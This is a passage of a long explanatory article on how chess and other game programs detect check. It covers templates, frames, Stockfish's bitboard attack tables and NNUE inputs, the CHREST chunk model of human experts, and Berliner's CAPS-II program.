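# How game-playing programs recognise board situations such as check

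## What does it mean to recognise check, and in what ways could a program do it?

To play well, and in chess even to play legally, a game-playing program has to recognise certain situations on the board. The basic one in chess is check, a direct threat to capture the king. The closest equivalent in Go is atari, where the opponent can capture a group of stones on the next move. A program can recognise such situations by comparing the board with patterns in its memory, applying the rules of the game to a record of the pieces, using features that a neural network learned in training, or playing a move or two forward and inspecting the result. The problem is as old as computer chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the parts of a chess program while the computers that might run it were still being built, and nearly all of those parts involve check.

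### The rules of check

A chessboard has 64 squares. Letters a to h name its columns (files) and numbers 1 to 8 its rows (ranks), so e1 is at White's edge of the board and e8 is at the far end of the same file. Under the Laws of Chess of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), a piece attacks an enemy piece if it could make a capture on that piece's square, and a king under attack is in check.

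The rook attacks along its rank and file, the bishop along its diagonals, and the queen along all of these. None of them can pass over another piece, so a piece of either colour blocks the attack on the squares behind it. A knight attacks the nearest squares that are not on its own rank, file or diagonal, and nothing can block it. A pawn attacks the two squares diagonally in front of it, and a king attacks the squares next to it.

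A player may not make a move that leaves their own king in check. A player in check must therefore move the king to a safe square, capture the attacker or, if the attacker is a queen, rook or bishop, block its path. If none of these is possible, the position is checkmate and the game ends, so a king is never captured. If a player has no legal move but is not in check, the game is a draw by stalemate, so a program that detects check incorrectly could treat a draw as a loss.

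Under the Laws of Chess, a piece gives check even when it could not legally capture the enemy king because moving would expose its own. If White has a king on e1 and a rook on a8, and Black has a king on h8 and a rook on e8, the black rook cannot leave the eighth rank without exposing its king to the white rook, yet the white king is in check. A program that defined check as "the opponent has a legal move that captures the king" would miss this. Its definition would also be circular, since legal moves are themselves defined in terms of check.

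### One check in sixty-four

Suppose the only pieces on the board are a white king on e1, a black rook on e8 and a black king on h7, with White to move. White is in check because the e-file is open. White has no other piece that could block the check or capture the rook, so the king must leave the file by moving to d1, d2, f1 or f2. Adding a white pawn on e4 blocks the check and gives White six legal moves instead of four, because the king can also move to e2 and the pawn can advance.

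Six squares lie between the king and the rook. Each is either empty or occupied, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements. The rook gives check only when all six squares are empty.

Matching against a stored picture of the whole board is a poor way to recognise this. If the black king moves from h7 to g7, the picture no longer matches, though White is still in check. With just these three pieces, the black king could stand on any of 52 squares without affecting the check, and each would need its own picture. Shannon considered a "dictionary" holding every possible position with the right move for each, estimated that it would need roughly 10<sup>43</sup> entries, and dismissed the design as unfeasible. Accepting approximate matches makes things worse. The board with the pawn on e4 matches the stored picture on 63 of 64 squares, while the board with the black king on g7 matches on only 62.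 A program that went by overall resemblance would therefore rank the position without check as the closer match.

A program does much better to test for a relation between the pieces. A rook gives check when it stands on the enemy king's file or rank and every square between them is empty. This rule ignores the rest of the board and covers every rook check. Each of the 64 squares has 14 others in line with it, so the rule covers 896 pairings of king and rook squares.

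A detector can give correct answers without recognising check. One that always answered "no check" would be right on 63 of the 64 arrangements. One that looked only at e4 would sort the two example boards correctly but be wrong on 31 of the 64. To recognise check, a program needs some internal state that tracks whether there is a check across many different boards, and its choice of move has to depend on that state.

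### Five accounts

A template is a stored arrangement of pieces, usually with some open slots, that a program matches against the position. The whole-board picture is a template with no open slots. A more useful template would require a white king on e1, a black rook on e8 and six empty squares between them, and leave the other 56 squares open. It matches the open file wherever the black king stands, and it correctly fails to match once the pawn is on e4. But it also fails to match if the king and rook are both one file to the left, even though the king is still in check. (The chunk, the unit in psychological theories of chess memory, has the same limitation because it is a fixed group of pieces on particular squares.) Covering all rook checks against a white king would take 896 such templates, which a computer can easily handle. But each template covers only its own arrangement, so if the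 programmer forgot the d-file, the program would miss checks there. A template could let the squares themselves vary, as in "king on X, rook on Y in line with X, nothing between", but it would then be hard to distinguish from a rule.

Frames are more elaborate. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) defines a frame as "a data-structure for representing a stereotyped situation", such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation. Below them are slots, which Minsky also called terminals, and each slot can set conditions on what may fill it. Slots normally come with loosely attached default values, which better information can displace. A frame also carries information about how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if the expectation fails. When a frame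 does not fit, a network linking it to other frames supplies a replacement.

A frame for check by a rook might have slots for the king, the attacker and the line between them, require that the line be clear, and list the permitted kinds of reply as expectations. The open file fills every slot. With the pawn on e4, the line slot fails, but unlike a bare template, a frame can use that failure to point to another frame. Here that would be the frame for a pin, since the pawn may advance but could not capture on d5 or f5 without exposing its king. Default values are useful where a good guess is enough, but a program cannot guess about check under the rules of chess. If "clear" were the default for the line and the program accepted it without looking, it would mistake the position with the pawn for check.

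Minsky wrote about chess but did not explain how a program could detect check. He criticised minimax, the standard procedure in which a program assumes that each side will choose its best move and passes a single score back through the tree of variations. A low score marks a position as bad without recording why. He suggested using frames as summaries instead, such as a "fork" frame for a knight that lands where it threatens both check and the capture of a rook. The frame is activated when there are only two plausible moves and each loses the piece left unmoved. It could then recommend looking for an earlier move that would have added a defence to the knight's square. The fork frame takes the threat of check as given, so some other process has to find it. Minsky conceded that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them, and detecting check is one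 of the processes he left out.

A symbolic model is an explicit record of pieces and squares to which a program applies stated rules. Shannon's record was a list of 64 whole numbers between −6 and +6, with zero for an empty square, positive numbers for White and negative numbers for Black. The open-file position has 6 (the white king) at e1, −4 (a black rook) at e8, −6 (the black king) at h7 and zeros elsewhere. The position with the pawn also has a 1 at e4. To test for a rook check, the program starts at the king and reads outwards along the file and rank, stopping in each direction at the first nonzero number or the edge of the board. On the open file it reads six zeros and then −4, an enemy rook, so the king is in check. With the pawn in place, it reads two zeros and then 1, and stops. Shannon described a similar square-by-square procedure for listing a bishop's moves. The rook test does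 not depend on the king being at e1 or the rook at e8, so it works unchanged on every file.

A learned feature develops through training, without anyone writing the rule. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until some pattern of activity responds to a property of the position. For check, a simple unit could add 1 if a white king is on e1, add 1 if a black rook is on e8, and subtract 1 for each occupied square between them, becoming active when the total exceeds 1.5. The total is 2 when the file is open, so the unit is active, and 1 when the pawn is in the way, so the unit is inactive. This unit is a template in numerical form, but the term "learned feature" describes only where a detector came from, and training might produce one that computes something else. It might be more general, applying the same weights all over the board,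 or it might be cruder. For example, a unit that responded to a black rook on the king's file with no white pawn on that file would handle both example boards correctly but would wrongly become active if a white bishop on e2 blocked the rook.

A dynamic model recognises a situation by working out what moves the pieces could make next. Suppose White passes and Black moves the rook. On the open file it can go to e7, e6 and so on down to e1, where it takes the king, so White is in check. With the pawn on e4, the rook can go no further than taking the pawn, so the king is safe. To agree with the Laws, the program must allow Black moves that would expose Black's own king, because a pinned rook, like the one in the earlier example, still gives check. For a threat one move deep, this method differs little from reading along the file, but the difference grows for situations several moves deep, such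 as a forced checkmate.

"Dynamic" can also describe a continuous state that evolves over time without discrete symbols. A detector of this kind might keep a number for every square, let influence spread from the rook down the file, and let any occupied square absorb it. Once the numbers settled, the value at e1 would be high if the file was open and low if the pawn blocked it, all without simulating a move. Minsky distrusted such schemes and cited chess evaluation in support. "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it", he wrote, so it can guide an immediate decision but not further analysis. This objection has little force for check alone, which needs only a yes or no, but more when a program must work out which squares would block the attack. Used without qualification, "dynamic model" means the kind that plays moves forward.

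The five accounts can be combined. Shannon himself sketched a program that would use recognition of familiar situations to guide its search. It would keep an up-to-date analysis of the position (this knight is pinned, that rook must guard the back rank) and use it to suggest moves to calculate. He thought this would be much more efficient, but pointed out that a person can grasp a general situation from one or two examples, whereas a computer needs an exact description that includes every exception. He had in mind descriptions written by hand, and a network that learns from games is a way to avoid that work.

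### Where in a program the recognition happens

A conventional engine, a program that chooses moves, has four main parts. The board record stores the position, which modern engines usually pack into 64-bit numbers called bitboards. The move generator lists the moves each side can play. Search explores moves and replies, and evaluation scores the positions where the search stops.

Shannon's design treats check differently in its move generator, search and evaluation. The move generator lists moves piece by piece, then makes each one on the board, tests whether it leaves the mover's own king in check, and discards it if so. With the king on the open file, it would list five king moves and discard the one to e2. His improved search gives priority to moves that deliver check, since they leave the opponent so few replies. His evaluation formula has no term for check, but it values a king at 200,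 against 9 for a queen, so that losing the king outweighs everything else. A program whose search allowed the capture of kings could use that value to avoid walking into check, even if no part of it represented check.

A neural network takes the position as numbers, for instance one 8 × 8 grid of zeros and ones for each of the twelve kinds of piece, 768 numbers in all. It passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. In many game-playing networks, the last layers output a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game.

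On the open-file board, a policy that put nearly all its probability on d1, d2, f1 and f2 would be good evidence that the network is sensitive to check, provided ordinary code had not already removed the illegal moves. Where such code exists, the network may never need to rule them out. The check might barely change the network's value estimate, because a lone king against a king and rook is losing anyway. A program that combines a network with search can therefore have an exact rule for check in its move generator and an approximate feature for it, or none, in its network.

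Researchers can read the rule in the source code, but with a network they can examine only its weights and activations. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict a property of the position, such as check, from those activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations to see how the network's output changes.

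## How do conventional chess engines detect check?

Programmers write the check detector in a conventional engine, so anyone can learn how it works by reading the code. Stockfish is a good example because its source is public and it plays better than any human. Most of its code for handling check is in one file. This code is a symbolic model that uses stored tables of patterns to apply the rules quickly.

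### One bit per square

A Stockfish bitboard has one bit for each square. Bit 0 is a1, bit 1 is b1, and the numbering continues rank by rank to h8, which is bit 63. One bitboard marks all the rooks, another all the black pieces, and so on. To find the black rooks, the processor combines those two with an AND operation, which keeps only the bits set in both.

In the running example, the white king on e1 is bit 4, the black king on h7 is bit 55 and the rook on e8 is bit 60. The ray above the white king on the e-file consists of bits 12, 20, 28, 36, 44, 52 and 60. ANDing this ray with the bitboard of all occupied squares leaves only bit 60. On a ray that runs up the board, the lowest remaining bit is always the nearest piece. Here that piece is an enemy rook, so the king is in check. If a white pawn were on e4, the AND would leave bits 28 and 60. The nearest piece would then be the pawn, so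 the king would not be in check.

This is Shannon's outward scan with seven squares handled at once. Engines that store the board as a plain array still walk along the ray square by square, which takes less time than one might expect. In *Mailbox move gives check routine* (2021), a forum thread about such engines, one programmer argued that about 90% of tests for a checking move fail before the engine has to look for blockers, because the piece does not line up with the king. When a scan is necessary, it usually reaches one of the king's own pawns on the first square.

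An engine can detect knight checks without a scan. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sliding Piece Attacks*, the attacks of knights, kings and pawns depend only on where the piece stands, so an engine can compute a mask for each square when it starts up. For a king on e1, the knight mask contains bits 10, 14, 19 and 21, which are c2, g2, d3 and f3. If the AND of this mask and the enemy knights is nonzero, a knight is giving check.

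### Are the attack tables templates?

Stockfish also looks up the attacks of rooks, bishops and queens during play instead of tracing rays. The squares a rook on e1 attacks depend on which of 11 other squares are occupied: e2 to e7 on the file, and b1, c1, d1, f1 and g1 on the rank. The squares at the far ends of the lines do not matter, since a piece there has no squares behind it to block. The 11 squares can be occupied or empty in 2¹¹ = 2,048 arrangements. A rook in a corner has 12 relevant squares and so 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements, the number of patterns given in *Magic Bitboards and PEXT* (2026), a programmer's guide to the technique. A table covering every arrangement for every rook square would need 102,400 entries, which is small for a computer.

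The relevant bits are scattered across a 64-bit number, so the program needs a quick way to turn them into a table index. The usual method is the "magic bitboard", which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Magic Bitboards* calls a form of perfect hashing. The program keeps only the relevant bits, multiplies them by a constant chosen in advance for that square, and shifts the product right until only its top bits remain, which form the index. Some processors have an instruction, PEXT, that packs the relevant bits together without the multiplication.

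The constant must never map two arrangements with different answers to the same entry. Arrangements with the same answer may share an entry, as the programmer analog-hors notes in a tutorial on the method. For example, if a piece stands on e4, a rook on e1 can reach the same squares whether or not e5 is empty. The nearest obstacle in each direction can stop the rook at seven places up the file, four to the left and three to the right, so the 2,048 arrangements have only 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 different answers.

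Each arrangement in the table is a kind of template. The 11 squares it specifies must match exactly, while the others can hold anything. But it records only whether each of the 11 squares is occupied, not which piece is on it, and contains nothing about kings or check. The engine uses the same table to list ordinary rook moves.

A short routine can generate the table's entries, so nobody writes them by hand. For each square and each arrangement, it walks outwards and records where the rook would have to stop. Tannous (2007), who used separate tables for ranks, files and diagonals, noted that a program can build them at startup or load them from a file. A mistake in this routine would cause errors all over the board, whereas a forgotten template would affect only its own arrangement. The table stores results computed in advance from a rule. If the engine walked along each ray instead, it would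 search fewer positions per second but produce the same attack sets.

The test for check combines these lookups. A rook on e8 attacks e1 exactly when a rook on e1 would attack e8, so Stockfish takes the squares that a rook on the king's square would attack and keeps those that hold enemy rooks or queens. It does the same with bishop moves for enemy bishops and queens, and with the masks for knights, pawns and kings. On the open file, the only square left is e8. With the pawn on e4, the rook's attack set from e1 stops at e4, so no squares are left.

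The test ignores whether the attacking piece could legally move, which is consistent with the Laws of Chess, where a pinned rook still gives check. But elsewhere in the same file, when Stockfish estimates the result of a series of captures on one square, it leaves out pinned pieces for as long as the pieces pinning them stay in place.

### Pins, discovered checks and double checks

After each move, Stockfish stores a short record of the pieces giving check, the pieces that shield each king, the enemy pieces pinning them, and the squares from which each type of piece would give check to the opponent. This avoids making every candidate move and then testing both kings, which would be wasteful at the speed Stockfish searches. On the fastest hardware, it can search more than 500 million positions a second, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18.

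The code finds the shielding pieces by taking each enemy rook, bishop and queen that would attack the king if nothing stood in the way, and counting the pieces in between. If there is exactly one, it is a blocker, and it is pinned if it belongs to the king's own side. With the white pawn on e4, only that pawn stands on the line between the king and the rook on e8, so it is pinned. Stockfish lets a pinned piece move only along the line through its king. It doesn't need a separate description of a pin, whereas the frame for a rook check would.

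A blocker can also belong to the attacker. Suppose a black bishop stands on e5 in place of the pawn on e4, and it is Black's move. If the bishop moves to d6, it opens the file and the rook gives check, although the bishop itself does not attack the king. This is called a discovered check. If the bishop moves to c3 instead, it also attacks the king, along the diagonal through d2, so White is in double check.

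Stockfish tests whether a move gives check before making it. It first compares the bishop's destination with the stored squares from which a bishop would give check. Since c3 is one of them, the test stops there. Since d6 is not, the engine then tests whether the bishop was blocking a line of attack on the king and is leaving that line. Only if one of these tests finds a check does the engine run the full attack test on the new position to list the checking pieces, which are the bishop and the rook after the move to c3. Otherwise, it records that there are none.

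En passant needs special treatment. In this capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, and lands on the square the enemy pawn passed over. Two pawns leave the same rank at once, which can expose a king to a rook even though neither pawn was its only shield. Instead of relying on the stored record, the code works out which squares would be occupied after the capture and tests whether a rook, bishop or queen would then attack the king. For king moves, the code similarly removes the king from its current square before testing the new one. Otherwise, if a rook on e8 were checking a king on e4, e3 would wrongly seem safe because the king would still count as an obstacle on e4. In both cases the program tests a hypothetical board, so its symbolic model includes a small dynamic one.

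Handwritten rules can still omit an exception. The 2025 version of Stockfish recorded an en passant opportunity whenever an enemy pawn stood in the right place, even if a pin made the capture illegal. Two positions with identical legal moves could therefore count as different, which matters because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs three times. The 2026 code checks for such pins before recording the opportunity. This appears to be the fix for what the Stockfish 18 notes describe as a rare issue involving repetition, en passant and pins.

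### What an engine does with a check

The first use of check detection is to restrict the replies an engine generates. *Move Generation* (2026), another programmer's guide to Stockfish, lists check evasions as a separate category of moves. These are legal king moves, captures of the checking piece and blocks, or only king moves if two pieces give check.

The engine also uses the check record to tell checkmate from stalemate when no legal move remains. Stockfish scores a position as a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but if the player to move is in check, it first makes sure the position is not checkmate.

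Engines can also treat checks differently from other moves during search. *The Anatomy of Chess Programs* (Marsland, 1997) describes programs that search further along a line after a check, because the opponent has only a few replies. It also describes a final stage, the quiescence search, which follows captures and sequences of checks until the position is calm enough to score. Programmers often change such rules, so this account of the tradition may not match any particular engine today.

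Another technique that Marsland described is the null move, in which the program lets one side pass. If the other side still has a poor position after two moves in a row, the program abandons the line. A player in check cannot safely pass, because the opponent could then take the king, and Stockfish's code allows a null move only if there is no check. Stockfish therefore cannot detect check in the purest dynamic way, by letting White pass, because it must determine whether there is a check before it can try a pass. Its code for making moves also assumes that no move ever captures a king.

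Check causes a different problem for static evaluation, the score an engine gives a position without searching further. A player who is a queen ahead may be about to lose that queen because every legal reply to a check allows its capture. Engines usually search the replies and score the quieter positions that follow. Some programmers apply the same reasoning to training. *sable chess net*, a small hobby network, was trained without any positions in which the side to move was in check, because its developer argued that such positions depend on tactics, which a static score cannot judge.

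### The neural network inside Stockfish

For most of its history, Stockfish computed its static evaluation from chess concepts that experts wrote by hand. In August 2020 its developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" taken from shogi (Japanese chess) programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* contrasts the handwritten concepts with the network's "basic inputs". The developers removed the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. Researchers have used its terms as labels for probing other networks.

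The basic inputs record where each piece stands relative to a king. Stockfish 14 had 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 of them for each side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Each input combines one of 64 squares for that side's king, one of 64 squares for a piece, and one of 11 kinds of piece, with the two kings counted as one kind. Each input is on or off. From White's side, the open-file board turns on three inputs, which record a black rook on e8, a black king on h7 and the white king, all with the white king on e1. The pawn on e4 turns on a fourth. The first layer of the network adds up learned weights for the active inputs. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can adjust the old sums instead of recomputing them, which makes the network efficiently updatable.

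The input for "white king on e1, black rook on e8" is on whenever those two pieces stand on those squares, even if a pawn blocks the file between them. A network with only these inputs would have to learn from training that the pawn makes a difference.

In November 2025 the developers added a second set of inputs, called threat inputs. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reprints the developers' description, which defines them as pairs of pieces on particular squares, where the first piece attacks the second's square. In one series of 73,728 games on ARM processors, the new version scored 52% against the old one. That gain may not be due to the inputs alone, because the developers also trained a new network and changed how it stores its numbers. Threat inputs reached the public in Stockfish 18 at the end of January 2026.

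Stockfish computes these inputs from the same attack tables that it uses to detect check, so explicit code computes which lines are blocked before the network runs. A probe trained to detect blocked lines from this network's activations might therefore succeed only because the information was already in the input.

At first, the threat inputs included attacks on kings. On the open-file board, one of them would have encoded the rook's attack on the white king, which is the check. The developers removed all these inputs on 4 February 2026. According to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026), the change saved 13 megabytes and some computation, and passed two series of 33,664 and 46,896 games designed to catch any loss of strength.

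The network could plausibly do without inputs for attacks on kings. Players may not leave their own king in check, so an enemy piece can attack a king only when that king's side is to move. If the search avoids static evaluation in those positions, the inputs for enemy attacks are unnecessary. The other attacks on kings in the set were by pieces guarding their own king, which is pointless because a king cannot be captured.

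Since that change, the code that tracks attacks has produced no threat for the open-file board, because it leaves out the rook's attack on the king. For the board with the pawn, it produces one threat, the rook's attack on the pawn, which does not matter for check.

Stockfish 19, the latest major release, removes more threat inputs that its developers judged redundant, adds inputs for pairs of pawns, and drops the second, smaller network. According to a June 2026 developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026), the engine adds the contributions of the piece-square inputs and the threat inputs into a single running total.

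### Explicit rules around a self-taught network

Stockfish's developers trained these networks on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose own network learned from games against itself. Leela's network supplies both a policy and a value, so it influences the choice of move far more than Stockfish's network, which only scores positions. But Leela also uses an explicit board and a conventional move generator to determine which moves are legal.

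Leela's legal play is therefore no evidence that its network recognises check. The network's value estimates and its preferences among legal moves may still depend on an internal state that tracks check, but this remains an open question. Researchers looking for such a state still need an explicit rule to determine which positions are check. The software library lczerolens, built for studying Leela's networks, labels threats by using a rules-based board to test whether the opponent attacks any square holding a chosen type of piece. When that piece is the king of the side to move, the label shows whether that side is in check.

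## Have programs recognised positions by templates, frames or symbolic patterns?

Stockfish's attack tables resemble templates, but a routine computes them from the rules of chess. Other programs rely more on stored patterns. Some of their designers wanted to model how people see a chessboard, and others doubted that search alone could play well. The designers disagreed about what a pattern is, and few of them used patterns to detect check.

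### Chunks and templates in human memory

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players put back far more of the pieces than weak players. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained the difference with chunking theory. In their view, a master's short-term memory holds no more items than a beginner's, but each item can be a chunk, a familiar group of pieces stored in long-term memory. A master might remember a castled white king (king g1, rook f1, pawns f2, g2 and h2) as one item, while a beginner has to remember five.

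Fernand Gobet and Simon later extended the theory with templates. Each of their templates has a fixed core, like a chunk, and slots for details that vary from game to game. If a player often sees the same chunk with the surrounding pieces in different places, the chunk can become a template. The player can then fill in a slot, which is quicker than learning a new chunk for each variation.

This theory of memory explains how a player could remember that a white king is on e1 and a black rook on e8. To explain how the player knows the king is in check, the theory also needs a link from that group of pieces to the idea of check.

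### How CHREST learns chunks

CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures) is a computer model of human perception and memory based on chunking theory. Gobet and Peter Lane developed it, and researchers have tested it most on chess. Its long-term memory is a network of chunks, arranged mostly as a tree, and each chunk is a set of pieces on particular squares.

The network grows in two ways, called discrimination and familiarisation. In discrimination, CHREST is given a pattern that matches no stored chunk and creates a new chunk from part of it. In familiarisation, the pattern matches a chunk, and CHREST adds some of the pattern's remaining details to that chunk. Suppose a network has only one chunk, "white king on e1", and is given the open-file board. The board matches, so familiarisation could add the black rook on e8. A board with the king on d1 and the rook on d8 would not match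 the enlarged chunk, so CHREST would have to create another one, even though the two boards show the same kind of check.

CHREST's short-term memory holds references to up to four chunks in long-term memory. The model also simulates eye movements. At first it follows general heuristics, such as looking at the centre of the board or following a possible move from a piece. As it learns, a recognised chunk can direct its gaze to squares that would distinguish that chunk from related ones, and where it looks affects what it learns next.

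### Detecting check with chunks

*Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) applied CHREST to a check-detection experiment that the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma published in 1984. Saariluoma showed people a white king and one black piece and measured how quickly they decided whether the king was in check. His subjects were two beginners, three unrated amateurs, two experts and a grandmaster. The grandmaster took about a third as long as the beginners.

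Smith and colleagues created 20 simulated players at each of four sizes (100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes, where a node is one entry in the network of chunks). The simulated players learned mostly from 10,000 games between strong players. They learned the last tenth of their nodes from boards with only a king and one other piece, because checks are common in the fast games that many people play for practice. The test had 60 positions with a white king and a black queen, rook, bishop or knight, and the king was in check in half of them.

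A simulated player first looks at the board until it has found both the attacker and the king. If it recognises the pair as a stored chunk, it takes 10 milliseconds to follow a link from the chunk to the answer, "check" or "no check". If not, it imagines moving the attacker towards the king, then confirms the result by imagining the king moving towards the attacker. Each imagined move takes 100 milliseconds to start, plus 50 milliseconds a square for an expert or 100 for a novice.

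The rook on e8 is seven squares from the king on e1. An expert without the right chunk would need 100 + 7 × 50 = 450 milliseconds to move the rook down the file, and a novice would need 800. If the return trip takes as long, the totals are 900 and 1,600 milliseconds, compared with 10 for an expert who has the chunk.

The model is therefore a hybrid that uses a fixed template where it has one and a dynamic model otherwise. It also assumes that the link from each chunk to the right answer already exists. Such a link explains how an experienced player could recall that a position is check, but the player must first have worked this out in some other way, perhaps by imagining the move.

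In the first experiment, CHREST used its ordinary eye movements and was much slower than the human experts. Smith and colleagues suspected that people used a simpler strategy for such a simple task. In the second experiment, the simulated players went straight to one piece and noticed the other without moving their eyes if it was within two squares. Otherwise, they made one more eye movement. The average times were:

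| Nodes in the network | First experiment (ms) | Second experiment (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,705 | 1,320 |
| 1,000 | 1,403 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 1,301 | 883 |
| 100,000 | 1,068 | 606 |

The second set of simulated times was within 200 milliseconds of the human times at every level. The squared correlation (r²) between simulated and human times was 0.92 in the first experiment and 0.94 in the second. But each figure is based on only four averages, and almost any steady decline would correlate well with another. The first experiment's r² was 0.92 even though its simulated times for experts were far too long.

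Chunks also cannot explain all of the improvement, because Smith and colleagues gave the larger networks faster timings. They added 57.1 milliseconds per piece to the two smallest networks, since Saariluoma had found that novices take longer to identify pieces. Removing this delay accounts for 114 of the 127 milliseconds gained between 1,000 and 10,000 nodes in the second experiment.

The drop from 100 to 1,000 nodes is also too large for chunks to explain. There are 4 × 64 × 63 = 16,128 ways to place a king and one of the four attackers, so even if every node held a different placement, 1,000 nodes would cover only 6% of them. The faster imagined moves may account for this drop. Smith and colleagues do not say at how many nodes the faster moves begin. If they begin at 1,000 and the attacker is typically three squares away, the two imagined moves would take 300 milliseconds less, close to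 the actual drop of 310.

The better evidence for chunks comes from the last step, when the networks grew from 10,000 to 100,000 nodes and the players already had the expert timings. About 10,000 of the nodes in the largest networks came from the special training, enough to cover 62% of the possible positions, and the players' times fell by another 277 milliseconds. This fits the hypothesis of Smith and colleagues that knowledge explains most of the difference that remains after accounting for the known differences in speed.

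The human data in the comparison are also weak. They come from only eight people, and Smith and colleagues had to read the response times from a published graph. They also had to estimate the share of training spent on two-piece boards, though they chose it before running the model. The simulated players made no errors, whereas people gave the wrong answer on 3.0% of trials, and the two experts were the least accurate, with errors on 4.1%.

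The test positions also contained no third piece, so nothing could block a check. On the board with a white pawn on e4, the pair "white king on e1, black rook on e8" is still present, and a player who recognised it and followed its link would wrongly answer "check". The chunk would have to include the empty squares between the two pieces, or the player would have to look along the file before trusting it. Smith and colleagues left boards with more pieces for later work and expected those boards to need more complicated strategies.

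Their theory makes predictions that could distinguish it from a general increase in speed. If players rely on chunks, one player's times should vary more from position to position, because only some pairs will be familiar. Performance should also level off above grandmaster strength, since there are only 16,128 pairs to learn.

### Attack relations and abstract roles

CHREST examines one pair of pieces at a time, but in 2001 Eyal Reingold, Neil Charness and colleagues published evidence that expert players can take in several attack relations at once. They showed players small boards with a king and one or two possible attackers. On some trials they coloured one of the attackers and asked whether that piece was giving check. Players who examined the attackers one by one could have ignored the other piece. But experts were slower to say that the coloured piece was not giving check when the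 other piece was, which suggests that they had registered the other piece's attack without meaning to.

A model based on chunks could account for this result if it recognised several chunks in parallel. The result is harder to explain if players imagine each attacker's move in turn. The same research group also found that stronger players make better use of peripheral vision. Smith and colleagues cited that finding to explain why their second experiment, which gave everyone the same peripheral vision, made weak players too fast.

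Alexandre Linhares questioned the idea of chunks, arguing that experts encode the roles pieces play in relation to each other, such as attacking, defending or blocking, and that the exact squares matter less. If he is right, a player who knows the check on the e-file does not need to learn it again on the d-file. Replacing the e4 pawn with a bishop would also leave the roles unchanged, with one piece attacking along the file and another blocking it. A system of chunks would treat these as different groups of pieces.

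### CAPS-II and the hypothetical king

Hans Berliner, a strong correspondence player, built a chess program around relations of this kind at Carnegie-Mellon University. His *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) pointed out that chess programs had made almost no progress since 1968, when the best played slightly below the level of the median tournament player. He thought the standard design was close to its limits. It searched to a fixed depth and could not take account of anything just beyond it, a problem he called the horizon effect. He accepted search as a way to verify a good move, but not to discover one. He thought a program should recognise what was happening on the board and search only the moves relevant to it.

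Berliner's chess program, CAPS-II, starts from the basic moves of the pieces and builds up relations between pieces and squares. *A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* (Berliner, 1975) defines the most basic of these relations, DIR, in terms of check. A piece has the DIR relation to a square if it would check an enemy king there.

Defining attack by whether a piece would check an imaginary king on a square works better than defining it by whether the piece can move there. A white pawn on e4 cannot move to d5 when that square is empty, but it would check a black king there, so it has the DIR relation to d5. A pinned rook also keeps its DIR relations, because it would still check a king on those squares.

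Other relations describe a piece that would have DIR if something were not in the way. They depend on the colour of the blocking piece and on whether it has a DIR relation of its own to the same square. Applied to the black rook on e8 and the white king on e1, they give these results:

| Piece on e4 | Relation of the e8 rook to e1 | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | DIR | The rook gives check |
| White pawn | OBJ | The pawn is pinned |
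| White rook | ETHRU | The blocking piece also covers e1 |
| Black bishop | DSC | Moving the bishop would uncover a check |
| Black queen | OTHRU | The queen gives check, with the rook behind it |

Each relation in CAPS-II applies to any suitable piece and square, so it corresponds to a rule with variables. In this respect the program is closer to a symbolic model than to a collection of templates, and closer to Linhares's roles than to CHREST's chunks.

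CAPS-II then uses the relations to work out whether each piece is safe. As it does so, it records the pieces' duties, such as a knight's defence of a particular square. This lets it predict some effects of a move without playing it. If a piece has to defend two squares and cannot do both, a capture on one may win material on the other. Many programs of the time searched every check and capture in case one worked, but CAPS-II could dismiss a check that lost material if the check disrupted none of the duties of the opponent's pieces.

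### From recognition to a choice of moves

At each position in its search, CAPS-II is in one of six "goal states", each of which allows only certain kinds of move. One state is for finding attacking moves, and three others are for different kinds of defence. The program first tests whether the king is in check. If so, it enters the state KING IN CHECK, generates all the legal moves and tries them, starting with the most promising.

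Berliner also wanted the program to learn more than a low score from a failed line of play. When a line fails, CAPS-II compiles a description of how the opponent succeeded. The description lists the pieces that moved, the squares they went to, the squares they crossed, the pieces that were attacked and the lines of attack.

In one of his examples, White threatens to play the queen to e8 with check. Black's only legal reply is to capture the queen with a rook, and a white rook then recaptures with checkmate. CAPS-II, playing Black, first tries an unrelated pawn move, which allows this mate. The description it gets back includes e8, the squares e3 to e7 that the white rook crossed, and f8, which lies between e8 and the black king.

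The program now compares the description with the pawn move, checking whether the pawn went to one of the critical squares, later became a target, or left a square that the white rook needed to cross. If such tests find no connection, the threat must have existed before the pawn move. CAPS-II then generates only moves that might interfere with the threat, for example by moving the king, blocking a line or guarding a critical square. Berliner called this part of the program the Causality Facility.

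The same method can improve an attack. In another position, the white king is on h1, and Black has a bishop on h2 with a rook behind it on the h-file. Any bishop move uncovers a check from the rook. The program first finds that Black can draw by moving the bishop back and forth, giving check forever. It then tries moving the bishop to c7, sacrificing the rook on h1 and giving check with the queen on h4, but White blocks by moving the queen to h3.

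The description now includes the white queen's path. One of the checks still on the program's list puts the bishop on g3, which blocks that path. The program moves this check up the list, tries it and finds a forced mate in five. But it does not recognise that the checks uncovered by moving the bishop to different squares are versions of one idea, so it has to search them separately. Berliner noted that the program could not detect the similarity between two of them.

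### What CAPS-II could solve

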